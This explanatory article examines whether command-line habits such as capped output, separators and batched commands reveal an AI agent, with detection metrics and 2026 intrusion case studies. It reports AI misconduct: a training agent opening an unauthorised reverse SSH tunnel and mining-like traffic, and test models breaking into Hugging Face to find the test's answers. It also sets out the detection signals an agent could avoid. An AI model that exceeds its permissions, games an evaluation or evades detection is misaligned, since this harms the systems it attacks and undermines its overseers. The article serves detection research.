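# Can tool-use habits reliably reveal whether an autonomous AI model is acting?

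## What an observer sees when an AI agent uses a computer

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by repeatedly choosing an action, reading the result and choosing the next one. Some agents work through a command line, where the user controls a computer with typed text. These agents have recognisable tool-use habits. They write commands to suit a model reading the output, for instance by cutting long output short. Such habits can give good reason to suspect that a model composed a series of commands, especially when several occur together and other evidence agrees. They do not prove it on their own, and they show very little about whether a person is directing the model.

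The question became practical in 2026. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) described an intrusion of 10 May that Clark's team at the security company Sysdig attributed to an agent, partly because of the shape of its commands. In November, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks* (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026) reported campaigns in which attackers' agents used standard tools but still left distinct traces. The same month, Switzerland confirmed its first five cyberattacks with AI agents. Four succeeded, two of them against critical infrastructure, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). How an investigator could tell that an agent was acting depends on how agents work and which records the investigator holds.

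### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To act on a computer it needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies its tools, runs its commands and passes back the results. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, sets out the cycle for Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent:

1. The harness assembles a prompt from general instructions, descriptions of the available tools, a few facts about the computer (such as the current folder) and the user's request.
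2. The model answers with a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. It might ask for `cat README.md`, a command that prints the contents of a file.
3. The harness runs the command and adds both the tool call and its output to the end of the prompt.
4. The model receives the whole lengthened prompt. It either makes another tool call, which sends the process back to step 3, or writes a closing message to the user.

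One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls. Their output accumulates in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once, and when the output grows too large, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Each line of output the agent reads therefore takes up room that later steps may need, a constraint that doesn't apply to a person scrolling past a long listing.

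Bolin notes that users can point Codex at any server with a compatible interface, so recognising the harness does not show which model is behind it. An agent also doesn't have to be a commercial product. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) counts any software as an agent if it reaches a language model, turns the model's output into actions in a loop, and has tools such as a browser or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). A few dozen lines of Python are enough to meet this definition.

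### Four candidates behind a session

Suppose a server's log holds forty commands from one login. A person may have typed them, reading each result before deciding on the next command. A script may have issued them, following steps fixed in advance, with no model making choices during the run. An agent may have chosen them one at a time. Or a person may have been directing an agent by setting its target, approving its steps or intervening when something went wrong.

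Speed rules out a person typing unaided, but little else. Clark concedes that sophisticated scripts are also fast and do many things in parallel. He thinks the real question is whether someone wrote the commands before the session or a model composed them during it. Even a confident answer doesn't settle some cases. A model may have written the commands although no agent is running, as when a script it wrote in advance runs without it or a person pastes in commands that a chatbot suggested.

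Evidence that a model composed a set of commands may not be evidence that no person is in charge, and vice versa. A command that a person approved can be identical to one that nobody looked at. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives some idea of how much supervision varies. Newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, let it run without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not simply stopped watching.

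Attackers also direct the models they use. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers a hacktivist with stolen API keys (the credentials that give a program access to a model), several individuals after money, and a state espionage operator, each of whom used models to sustain a campaign against many victims. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a case in which people directed a system called `exploit_agent` at its victims, though perhaps nobody was typing while it ran.

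### Three vantage points

The owner of an attacked system usually has the least evidence to work with. According to *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026), such a defender sees the network requests that arrive and, if the attacker gains a foothold on the system, the commands that run there. The defender cannot see the attacker's machine, the messages between harness and model, or tool calls that never touch the target. Pasquini and colleagues call this setting "blind and passive" because the defender sees only the effects of the agent's actions and cannot question the model. Sysdig's investigators were in a similar position. They had a recorded stream of commands, with times and source addresses, and had to infer what had produced it.

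A website that an agent visits can use code in the page to record clicks, scrolling, key presses and the gaps between them. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) found that the useful signals were the rate of mouse-movement events and the almost constant time for which each click held the button down. It also tested four measurements based on the idea that an agent pauses while the model computes and then acts in a burst, but removing them did not reduce the share of agents caught. Both useful signals come from the software that operates the browser, and a plain script may use the same software. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, found that scripts and agents built on the same browser tools had identical network fingerprints (features of how a program opens its connections).

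An observer can see much more on the machine where the agent runs. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that checks running processes, network connections, installed software, configuration files and traces of past activity. Claude Code left evidence of every kind they looked for. The only evidence from a home-made Python agent was a connection to a model provider and a shell it had started.

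The service a program connected to was a better sign of an agent than the program's behaviour. Canale and Soulis also ran what they call behavioural twins, the same programs talking to a service that has nothing to do with AI. Two detection rules based only on the pattern of processes and connections flagged every twin. The full detector, which checks which service is at the other end, flagged none of them and caught every agent in most of its five runs. This was a small test on a single workstation. The detector also missed agents inside a Linux environment running under Windows, and it detected an agent that worked intermittently in only about one scan in three.

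Few victims of an intrusion get to examine the attacker's machine, but attackers do make mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues describe a campaign in which the attacker accidentally exposed session logs and configuration files. Investigators at Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, could therefore name both the model (DeepSeek) and the harness (Hermes Agent).

The model's provider sees the most, because the loop sends it the conversation so far, including command output, with each request. The provider can read what the user asked for and what the model did about it, which neither of the other observers can count on. But it cannot see beyond the conversation. Anthropic has no reliable way to join separate requests from outside customers' software into sessions. It cannot tell whether a financial trade its model ordered went through, and it believes that many apparent data thefts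 in its records were tests. Of nearly a million tool calls it sampled, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats that figure as an upper bound because its classifier sometimes found human involvement where there was none, though a person may also review an agent's work later, where the provider cannot see it. Some customers also arrange for the provider to keep none of their data, an option that Bolin describes for OpenAI. When an agent runs an open-weight model on its owner's hardware, no provider sees its activity.

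*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper on training an agent model called ROME, describes an incident that the team traced to the agent only after combining several records. A firewall flagged a burst of violations from the training servers, including attempts to reach internal systems and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. From these alerts alone, the team wrongly took it for an ordinary security problem, perhaps a wrong setting or an outside break-in. When the violations kept recurring with no clear pattern in time, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its system telemetry (the record of commands, requests and timings that a system's owner can see) and with the records of the training runs. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code, and the model's logs contained the calls responsible. In one instance the agent had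 opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection through which an outside machine can get in. The team could trace all this because it controlled the servers, the harness and the model.

### Detecting, naming and judging authority

Reports on agents often treat three tasks as one, though each needs different evidence. Detecting an agent means determining whether a model, rather than a person or a script, chose the actions. Identifying it means determining which model or harness was used. Judging its authority means determining whether someone with the right to permit its actions had done so.

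A classifier that can identify which model is acting may not be able to tell whether the visitor is a model at all. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell 14 models apart by their behaviour on web pages, but they assume the observer already knows that the visitor is an agent. Given a person's visit, such a classifier would still return the name of a model. Identifying the model is also easier in a closed-set test, where the true source is always among the candidates the classifier has learned, than in an open-set test, where it may be none of them and the classifier has to recognise that. An investigator of a real intrusion nearly always faces the open-set problem.

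Commands don't show whether anyone authorised them. In Canale and Soulis's office example, an employee's coding agent does what the employee asked, using the employee's access rights, and company policy determines whether the agent is allowed. The ROME team could call its agent's behaviour unauthorised because it could compare the actions with the task prompts. Nobody had asked for a tunnel or for mining, and the tasks required neither. If an engineer had asked for the tunnel, the firewall might have recorded the same traffic.

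### How researchers score a detector

Four measures recur in this research, and they can give quite different impressions of the same detector. For example, given ten sessions, four of them by agents, a detector might flag three of the agent sessions and two of the others.

Accuracy is the share of all sessions that the detector labels correctly. Here it labels three agent sessions and four other sessions correctly out of ten, so its accuracy is 70%. Accuracy can make a detector look better than it is when agents are rare. If only two sessions in a hundred come from agents, a detector that never flags anything is 98% accurate.

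The false-positive rate is the share of non-agent sessions that the detector wrongly flags. The example has six such sessions, and the detector flags two of them, a rate of 33%.

F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right (three of five, or 0.60), and recall, the share of agents that the detector catches (three of four, or 0.75). It is twice their product divided by their sum, which comes to 0.67 here. F1 is high only if both are high. With several classes, researchers often compute F1 for each and report the plain average, called macro-F1.

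AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to detectors that give each session a score instead of a yes or no. It is the chance that a randomly chosen agent session scores higher than a randomly chosen non-agent session. Suppose two agent sessions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two non-agent sessions score 0.6 and 0.2. The agent session scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a detector that scores every agent session above every non-agent session gets 1.

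Xu and Li's experiment on a shopping website shows the measures at work on real visits. One of their classifiers, a logistic regression, sorted 600 test visits like this:

| Actual visitor | Labelled a person | Labelled a script | Labelled an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person (24 visits) | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Script (360 visits) | 0 | 313 | 47 |
| Agent (216 visits) | 0 | 0 | 216 |

Its accuracy is 92% and its F1 for agents is 0.90. It missed no agent, but it flagged 47 of the 384 visits that were not by agents, a false-positive rate of 12%. All 47 were by scripts, so the rate depends heavily on the mix of scripts and people among the other visitors. It would have been 13% on the scripts alone and zero on the people alone, though the 24 visits by people came from only four participants.

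## Why agents limit, label and bundle their commands

An agent cannot react to a command's output until its next tool call, whereas a person at a terminal can stop a long listing partway or press a key when a program waits for one. Most tool-use habits work around this limitation or save room in the context window. People and scripts sometimes do the same things for similar reasons, so none of these habits is unique to agents.

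### Capping the output

The command `ls -l | head -20` lists the contents of a folder but shows only the first 20 lines. The vertical bar, or pipe, passes one program's output to another. Here it passes the list to `head`, which keeps the beginning. The `tail` program keeps the end, where many test programs print their summary. To read part of a file, an agent might use `sed -n '40,80p' notes.txt`, which prints lines 40 to 80.

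Capping a command's output saves room at every later step, because earlier output stays in the prompt. In an early release of SyFI TraceLab, a public collection of coding-agent records from the University of Washington, the median step by Claude reprocessed about 126,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that models handle), while the median addition was 857. For Codex, the figures were about 116,000 and 886. A listing of 5,000 files at ten tokens a line would add 50,000 tokens to each later step until the harness shortened the conversation. Caching reduces the computation needed for repeated text but doesn't free any room.

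Administrators also limit output, for instance to see the newest lines of a log, and scripts use `head` to list the ten largest folders on a disk. But a person can scroll back to what they missed, and a script can save the full output to a file.

An agent could also save the output to a file, but often doesn't. In a write-up of *agent-shell*, a program that saves command output for agents, one developer complains that agents guess at the wording of an error, filter a long test run for it, find nothing, and rerun all the tests. The developer's own Claude records contained 541 episodes, one of them 342 attempts long, in which the agent made at least two narrow attempts on the same target before reading it in full.

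### Separators and batching

In `date; echo '---'; uptime`, the middle command prints a line of dashes between the date and the time since the computer started. Someone typing these commands separately doesn't need the dashes, because the prompt reappears after each result. An agent gets the output of a whole tool call as one block, so the dashes show where one result ends and the next begins. If one of several commands prints nothing, separators also show which one it was. Scripts that collect information for a support desk also print headings, so that someone can find their way around the combined report.

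Some separators come from the harness. The sample code in Anthropic's *Bash tool*, a guide for developers who build their own harness, keeps one shell open and makes it print a long random string after every command. The harness uses this string to detect the end of the output and removes it before passing the result to the model. Someone recording the shell's input would see a marker that the model didn't write.

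Separators are useful mainly because agents run several commands in one tool call. For example, `pwd && ls && git status` shows the current folder, its contents and any uncommitted changes to the project. The `&&` runs each command only if the one before it succeeded, whereas a semicolon runs the next command regardless.

Batching commands saves a lot of time because the model is usually much slower than the commands. In the SyFI TraceLab records, Claude's median time to generate a step was 7.2 seconds, while its median tool call took 0.115 seconds. Five quick checks in separate calls would need about 36 seconds of model time. Combined into one call, they might need little more than seven seconds, plus the extra time to write the longer command. Codex had a smaller gap, with medians of 5.7 and 0.9 seconds.

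A harness can also make batching necessary. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, Claude Code runs each shell command in a separate process, so a setting made with `export` is gone by the next call. An agent sorting a file under particular language rules therefore has to apply the setting and run the sort in the same call. For a person at an ordinary prompt, the setting would last until they logged out.

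Agents can also batch with a here-document, which passes several lines of text to a program as though they came from a file. For example, `sqlite3 shop.db << 'EOF'`, followed by two queries and a closing `EOF`, sends both queries to a database at once. Agents also use here-documents to create files. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (2026) found that 29.2% of 153,496 commands that changed something or ran code wrote a file with `cat`, typically from a here-document. Installation scripts also write configuration files this way, and experienced users routinely chain commands such as `make && make install`.

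### Error messages, pagers and comments

Command-line programs send results to one channel, standard output, and error messages to another, standard error. A terminal normally shows both. Adding `2>&1` to a command merges standard error into standard output, while adding `2>/dev/null` discards the error messages.

Merging error messages into standard output helps when the reader needs to know why something failed. A pipe normally carries only standard output, so `python3 check.py 2>&1 | tail -20` uses `2>&1` to send errors through the 20-line limit too. Discarding error messages helps when failure is expected and uninteresting. For example, `ls notes.txt todo.txt 2>/dev/null` lists whichever of the two files exist and prints no error for a missing one.

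Accounts differ on whether agents merge error messages with a command's results or discard them. The developer of the `agent-shell` program says agents merge errors in everything they run. Clark, who cites the shape of commands as evidence of an agent, lists discarded errors as a feature of every command in the Sysdig intrusion. Both generalisations seem too strong. Two of the database queries that Clark prints merge their errors, while the searches for files that might not exist discard them. One would expect this mixture if the choice depends on the job. Many people also do both, discarding the "permission denied" messages from a search of the whole disk but having a nightly script write its errors and results to the same log.

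The effect of adding `2>&1` depends on the harness. Anthropic's sample harness already merges the two output channels, so the addition makes no difference unless the command also has a pipe or writes to a file. The shell tool described in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) returns the channels separately, along with the exit code, a number that indicates whether the command succeeded.

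Pagers, which show long text one screen at a time and wait for a keypress, are a more serious obstacle. In Anthropic's sample harness, a command that waits for input blocks the session until a time limit ends it. `git --no-pager log -5` avoids this by printing the last five changes to a project directly. Unattended scripts switch pagers off for the same reason, and some people do so because they dislike them. Git skips the pager when its output isn't going to a terminal, so agents may include the option when they don't need it.

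Explanatory comments have the least obvious use. An agent might write `# Check free space before copying` on the line above `df -h`, although the shell ignores anything after the `#`. The comment may help a person who has to approve the command. It could also influence the command that follows, because a model generates each token from the text before it. Neither explanation has evidence as direct as the timing figures for batching. People seldom type comments at a prompt, but they do paste commented commands from guides, and scripts often contain comments.

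### The same job done three ways

Suppose someone wants to see a project's files, its recent changes and its disk use. The project is in the folder `/srv/shop` and keeps its history in git, a program that records changes to files. A person might type four commands, one at a time:

```
cd /srv/shop
ls
git log
du -sh .
```

The third command opens the history in a pager. The person reads a screen or two, presses `q` and runs the fourth. They add no caps or labels, because they decide how much to read and the prompt separates the results. If `ls` shows an unfamiliar folder, they may look inside it before opening the history.

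A maintenance script might do the job every week and leave a report:

```
#!/bin/sh
# Weekly report on the shop project
cd /srv/shop || exit 1
{
  echo "== Files =="
  git ls-files
  echo "== Changes this week =="
  git log --since="7 days ago" --oneline
  echo "== Disk use =="
  du -sk .
} > /var/log/shop-report.txt 2>&1
```

The script has separators and a comment, and it merges errors into its output, all to the benefit of whoever reads the report. It doesn't limit the output, because a file has plenty of room. It stops if the folder is missing, a problem its author had to foresee. Otherwise it runs the same commands each week, regardless of the results.

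An agent might put everything into one tool call:

```
# Get an overview before changing anything
cd /srv/shop
ls -la | head -40
echo '--- recent changes ---'
git --no-pager log --oneline -n 10 2>&1
echo '--- disk use ---'
du -sh * 2>/dev/null | sort -rh | head -10
```

The agent's command limits its results to 40 files, ten changes and the ten largest items. It includes git's errors in the output, which will show if the folder has no history, but discards `du` errors about folders it cannot open. Its comment refers to the current task, whereas the script's comment describes a recurring job. Once the output comes back, the model might look inside the largest folder, a step that depends on what the output shows.

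The log determines how much of this an observer can see. A log of the full command text shows all of it. A log of which programs started would show `head`, `git`, `du` and `sort`, but not comments, redirections or, usually, `echo`, because the shell handles those itself. They would still appear if the harness passed the whole text to a new shell as an argument and the log included arguments. The harness in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* starts its shell this way.

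### How common the habits are

By July 2026 TraceLab held 665,453 steps from 52 users of Claude Code and Codex. Shell calls made up 57% of all tool calls. SyFI TraceLab split each one into the programs it ran and found that the two agents behaved very differently:

| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Shell calls | 158,610 | 264,670 |
| Calls that ran more than one program | 84.2% | 28.7% |
| Programs per call, on average | 5.62 | 1.53 |
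| Uses of `echo` per 100 calls | about 143 | about 3 |
| Uses of `head` or `tail` per 100 calls | about 76 | about 6 |

The last two rows are calculated from the published totals and percentages. TraceLab describes Claude's heavy use of `echo` as a way of labelling results and reporting progress, but `echo` can print any text, so not every use is a separator.

Codex has its own way of limiting what it reads. A quarter of the programs it ran were `sed`, which can print a chosen range of lines, and another 4.6% were `nl`, which numbers lines. An investigator who looked only for dashes and `head` would miss much of Codex's ordinary work.

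The original traces in SyFI Lab's *TraceLab* (2026) came from the lab's own everyday research and development, so they reflect one group's projects and preferences. The published analysis doesn't count comments or redirections, so it can't show whether agents more often merge errors or discard them. *TraceLab* also has no matching record of people doing the same work.

The `agent-shell` developer's records show a similar pattern for Claude, with 62.8% of roughly 197,000 shell commands piping their output into a filter such as `grep`, `head` or `sed`. However, the records come from one heavy user's sessions, and some of these commands may have been plain searches, since `grep` selects lines by content.

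Agents also batch commands outside programming. Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Is Bash All You Need?*, gave Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 office tasks with a shell as their only tool. Between 94% and 97% of calls were "composed", a broad category that includes pipes, chains, loops and multi-line programs. The median call contained four commands in a simulated software company, but only 1.5 in tasks from banking, consulting and law, because the models tended to write longer programs for analysing files.

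In the banking, consulting and law tasks, GPT-5.5 used here-documents in 83% of calls and Opus 4.8 in 17%. Opus 4.8 chained commands with `&&` or `||` in 49% of calls, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5. The `||` operator runs the next command only if the previous one failed.

GPT-5.5 was also the most common model in TraceLab's Codex records, where 71% of shell calls ran a single program. In the simulated company, GPT-5.5 ran a median of four commands per call. The tasks and counting methods differ, but the contrast suggests that the low rate of batching in Codex is not a fixed property of GPT-5.5.

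Agents sometimes rarely bundle commands even when the harness allows only one shell call per step. In *Agentic Repository Mining* (2026), an agent based on Claude Sonnet averaged about 1.4 commands per step while exploring software projects under that rule, and one based on a Mistral model averaged about 1.1. Their most frequent commands still included `head` and `grep`, which limited how much they read.

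### What comes from the model, its instructions and the harness

A habit that changes when only the model changes probably comes from training. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) analysed 143,209 runs in which agents tried to fix problems in software projects. In a generic harness, Claude Opus 4.6 used `sed -n` for 6.9% of its file reads, while its successor, Opus 4.7, used it for 58.8%. Over four releases, from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5, the share of test commands with a "quiet" option, which shortens the output, rose from 22.7% to 99.8%. A profile of an agent's habits can therefore go out of date with a single release.

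In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) further trained an open model on 363 office tasks, none of which involved software engineering. When the model then worked on code, it reread less, and the share of runs that included a formal test nearly doubled.

Models can also pick up habits from examples. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) describes 11,255 expert runs collected to train agents, in which `head` and `tail` were among the commonly used commands. The `agent-shell` developer attributes agents' constant filtering to training. That is plausible, but one person's session records are not enough to separate the effect of training from the effect of Claude Code and its instructions.

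Instructions account for some differences between agents. The prompt that OpenAI publishes for Codex tells the model to search with `rg`, a fast alternative to `grep`. In TraceLab, `rg` made up 9.6% of the programs Codex ran, while Claude relied on `grep`. In December 2025, dylan-hurd-oai (2025) proposed a change to Codex's prompt involving a passage on reading files in chunks of at most 250 lines. The passage warned that the harness would cut command output at 10 kilobytes or 256 lines. Those instructions give a model an immediate reason to request less output, whatever it learned in training.

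The harness can nearly eliminate a habit. When Badertdinov and Golubev ran Opus 4.8 in Claude Code instead of the generic harness, at the same reasoning effort, the share of file reads that used `sed -n` fell from 61% to 2.8%. Claude Code has a dedicated tool for reading files, and in their data the previous model, Opus 4.7, used such built-in tools for 90.5% of its reads. Claude Code had no similar substitute for the quiet test option, which remained in about 98% of Opus 4.8's test commands.

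Those tools work on the machine where Claude Code is running. An agent that logs in to a remote server would generally have to read the server's files with shell commands, so a habit that is rare in Claude Code's local work could reappear in the server's log.

Harnesses also cut output themselves. Claude Code normally gives the model up to about 30,000 characters from a successful command. If the output is longer, the model gets a short preview from the start and the location of a file with the rest. For a failed command, the limit is about 10,000 characters, taken from the beginning and end. The harness makes these cuts after the command runs, so the logged command may not show that the output was limited.

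Time limits vary just as much. Claude Code allows a command two minutes by default and usually moves it to the background if it takes longer. *Breaking Down Bash Commands in TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) reports that Codex waits only about a second, then leaves the command running in the background and checks on it through further tool calls. Those checks don't start new shell commands, so a command log would show a gap while the agent was still making tool calls.

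The harness also determines whether an agent batches its work as one long command or several short ones. Claude can request several shell commands in one reply, and Anthropic tells developers to run them in order. *The Official Codex Prompting Guide* (2026), an article on OpenAI's advice to developers, describes an instruction to plan all necessary reads and then issue them as one parallel batch. On a server, such a batch might look like a burst of individual commands with no separators.

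That arrangement changed with GPT-5.6, according to *The GPT-5.6 Serialisation Tax* (2026). Codex now has the model write a small program that makes the calls, and the program often runs independent operations one after another when they could run at the same time. The article reports that this uses 27–45% more tokens. Someone observing the same job might therefore see a burst of commands from one version and a slower series from the next.

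Security rules can also suppress these habits. A sample check in Anthropic's guide rejects pipes, redirections and `&&` when they appear as separate words. An agent under that check could not chain commands or pipe output into `head` in the usual way, so its log would look more like that of a person typing one simple command at a time.

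## Intrusions attributed to agents from their commands

In 2026, investigators attributed several intrusions to agents, often citing the habits described above. In most cases, nobody outside the investigating company is known to have confirmed the attribution. The clearest exception is the July break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The confirmation came from matching stolen credentials, not from the style of the commands.

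### Eight sessions in 113 seconds

The intrusion that Sysdig recorded on 10 May began with a flaw in marimo, a program for running Python code in a web browser. The intruder copied two cloud credentials from the machine and, about an hour later, used them to fetch the private key to another server. Within 113 seconds, the intruder ran eight short sessions on that server, searching for more credentials and copying the contents of an internal database.

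Clark attributes the sessions on the second server to an agent on four grounds:

- The commands had five formatting signs: separators, a here-document carrying several database queries, capped output, an option that turns off the pager, and discarded errors.
- One block of commands opened with a comment in Chinese that means "See what else we can do".
- The intruder requested a database table called `credential`, although nothing on the server showed which application the database belonged to.
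- Later commands reused values from earlier results. A password from a file that the intruder searched at 19:31:40, for example, reappeared in a database query at 19:31:53.

Clark accepts that a well-made script could contain any one of the formatting signs. Because all five occurred in a short, improvised session, he considers AI the "clear-cut answer". He prints the commands from five of the eight sessions, which makes it possible to check how the signs were distributed:

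| Time | Purpose | Separators | Capped output | Here-document | Pager off | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19:31:22 | List containers and keys | Yes | In part | No | No | Discarded |
| 19:31:40 | Search for credentials | Yes | In part | No | No | Discarded |
| 19:31:53 | List the database's tables | No | 30 lines | No | No | Merged |
| 19:32:01 | Read one table | No | 40 lines | No | No | Merged |
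| 19:32:23 | Read six tables | No | No | Yes | Yes | Neither |

No session in the table shows more than three of the five signs, and none of the three database sessions discards errors. Clark's argument is about the intrusion as a whole, so this doesn't refute it. But five signs are easier to find across several sessions than in one, and two of them (the here-document and the pager option) appear only in the last session.

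Clark explains the caps by arguing that an agent limits output to keep useless rows out of its context window, yet the command in the last session requested six whole tables with no limit. The intruder may have wanted to keep the data rather than read it, or may have relied on the harness to shorten the result. But if agents only sometimes cap their output, the caps are weaker evidence than Clark suggests.

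### Tempo, guesses and reused values

Clark's account of the attack's speed is inconsistent. He describes one block of commands every ten seconds and, a few lines later, a "sub-second cadence". The times he prints are 8 to 22 seconds apart. He also says the whole attack took under an hour, but his timeline runs for 69 minutes.

The slower tempo fits his conclusion better. A model needs several seconds to write each step, as the TraceLab records showed, while commands less than a second apart would point more towards a script. The tempo is still too fast for ordinary typing. The credential search is about 270 characters long and came 18 seconds after the previous block, so typing it would have required roughly 180 words a minute, though someone could have pasted it.

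Clark gives weight to the sessions coming from six internet addresses. He thinks a person might leave a planning comment, but not while working from six addresses at that speed. However, he also explains that the intruder sent traffic through Cloudflare Workers, a service that runs small programs at many locations, and that the service automatically spread the requests across addresses. A person using the same relay could also appear to work from several addresses, so the addresses are weak evidence of who composed the commands.

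The comment "See what else we can do" is harder to dismiss because it sounds like a remark about work in progress rather than a description of a recurring job. It would fit an agent, but also a person pasting in suggestions from a chatbot.

The intruder may not have guessed the table name `credential`. Eight seconds before requesting that table, the intruder had asked the database for a list of its tables. If the query worked, the name could have been on the list. Clark doesn't print the result. The query as he prints it has quotation marks nested in a way that would make the database reject it, in which case the intruder would have had to guess. But the error may be in the article rather than the original command.

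Clark also writes that the six table names resemble those in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, except that no Langflow release has a table called `credential`. He infers that a model filled in a plausible name from general knowledge. A script written for Langflow would be unlikely to include a table that Langflow doesn't have, but a script written for another application might.

The reused values are the best evidence that the intruder wasn't a script running the same commands everywhere. Besides the database password, the intruder reused the identifier of a cloud secret from a list it had received 20 seconds earlier. Clark concedes that a script with enough code for reading results could do this too. But he argues that the intruder reused values where they were easy to pick out and guessed otherwise, which he thinks is typical of an agent. This argument depends partly on the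 intruder having guessed the table name.

The largest gap in the argument is that Clark gives no figures for how often these signs occur, alone or together, in sessions run by people or scripts. Without them, there is no way to calculate how much five of the signs should raise the probability of an agent. His evidence makes a simple fixed script unlikely and a model's involvement quite probable, but it can't show whether a person was approving the steps or passing them along. In a later article, Sysdig acknowledged that in May it had observed the agent's actions "but never its brain", because the model ran elsewhere.

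### When the separators change

On 29 May, Sysdig recorded another intrusion through the same flaw in marimo. In *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, Clark (2026) again concludes that an agent was responsible, but the commands looked different.

Of the five formatting signs from 10 May, only separators and some limits on output recurred in the commands that Clark prints. The separators were now text labels instead of lines of dashes. One command ran nine checks on the machine and put a label such as `_DOCKER_` or `_SOCK_` before each result, with `_END_` after the last. Later commands used headings such as `===SHADOW===` and `===SSH===`. Two of the nine checks limited their output to one line, and one merged its errors with its results. None of the printed commands used a here-document or a pager option, or discarded errors.

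The nine checks don't require a model. None of them depends on the result of another, so someone could have scripted them all in advance. Clark's case for an agent rests more on the steps that followed. The intruder chose a way out of the container (a sealed-off environment for running a program) that the checks had shown to be open, and Clark writes that each further step responded to the result of the one before. A script with a few branches could do some of this, but its author would have to anticipate each situation and write a branch for it.

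The intruder also tested its method of delivering code before relying on it. It sent the word `hello` in encoded form, then `hello` and `world` in two pieces, and checked that they decoded correctly. Clark regards this as the behaviour of an autonomous harness, but careful programmers do the same, so it's weak evidence by itself. The intruder's software also acted on an instruction that Sysdig had planted in a response, which is better evidence and doesn't depend on how the commands were formatted.

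A detection rule that matched `echo '---'` would have caught two of the five printed sessions from 10 May and none of the commands from 29 May. Adding `===SHADOW===` to the rule would help only until an agent chose another heading. On both dates, though, the separators divided the results of several commands that ran together. A rule could detect that use instead, for example by flagging any block in which commands that only print a fixed label alternate with commands that produce results.

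Such a rule would catch both intrusions, but it would also flag the weekly maintenance script in the previous section, which prints a heading before each part of its report. The more the rule allows for different wording in the headings, the more ordinary software it would flag. No published figures from these two cases show how many false alarms to expect.

Clark warned in May that an agent leaves a different fingerprint on every target because it composes its commands to suit what it finds. But in June he described the labelled sections as a convention that Sysdig had seen across other intruders using language models. The two statements are compatible if the first is about the exact text of the commands and the second is about their purpose.

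His advice in May was to watch for what an intruder is trying to do, such as reading credentials or copying a database. This is sensible for catching intrusions, but it doesn't help establish who or what is behind them, since people and scripts steal credentials too.

Sysdig has attributed other operations to agents, including JADEPUFFER, which it calls the first documented case of ransomware operated by an agent. It says the agent handled everything from the initial break-in, through a year-old Langflow flaw, to the extortion. More cases from one company don't by themselves make the method more reliable, because the team could be misreading the signs in the same way each time.

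### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes an intrusion into the company's systems to an autonomous agent framework. Hugging Face did not yet know which model was involved, but suggested it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight model.

Hugging Face's published reasons for attributing the intrusion to an agent were mostly its scale and organisation. The company's log contained more than 17,000 events, including many thousands of actions across a large number of short-lived sandboxes (temporary, isolated computing environments). The intruder's control channel moved itself between public web services. The software also appeared to be based on a harness for security research, though the company didn't explain how it could tell. It cited no separators, caps or other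 formatting signs.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (27 July 2026) gives a fuller account. An extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* puts the number of recovered actions between 9 and 13 July at about 17,600, an average of one every 22 seconds. A person could keep up that pace for an hour or so but hardly for four and a half days, though a script could easily do it.

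The company reconstructed these actions from the agent's own logs on an outside sandbox, so it could see much more than a victim who sees only the commands that reach its servers. If it already had those logs on 16 July, which the similar event counts suggest, it had more evidence for its first judgement than has been published.

The commands that Willison (2026) reproduces from the July account don't look much like the ones Sysdig recorded. One merges its errors with its results, but sends both to a file. None has a separator or a cap. These few examples illustrate how the attack worked, so we can't tell from them how common the formatting signs were in the full log. But they show that an investigator could see important parts of a genuine agent intrusion without finding any familiar formatting.

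On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models had carried out the attack during an internal test. The test measured how well models can exploit security flaws, and the models broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers. OpenAI later reported that a research model it had never intended to release carried out most of the attack, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved.

OpenAI had built and was running the models, but it didn't recognise them from the public description of the attack. It made the connection through credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the newly disclosed attack affected OpenAI. Three days later, OpenAI began investigating suspicious activity on its own network and found Hugging Face credentials there. When it asked Hugging Face to cancel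 them on 20 July, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

A contractor for Redwood Research and two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, then investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents coordinating the attack over several days through a shared message board. This outside investigation makes the case much better established than either of Sysdig's.

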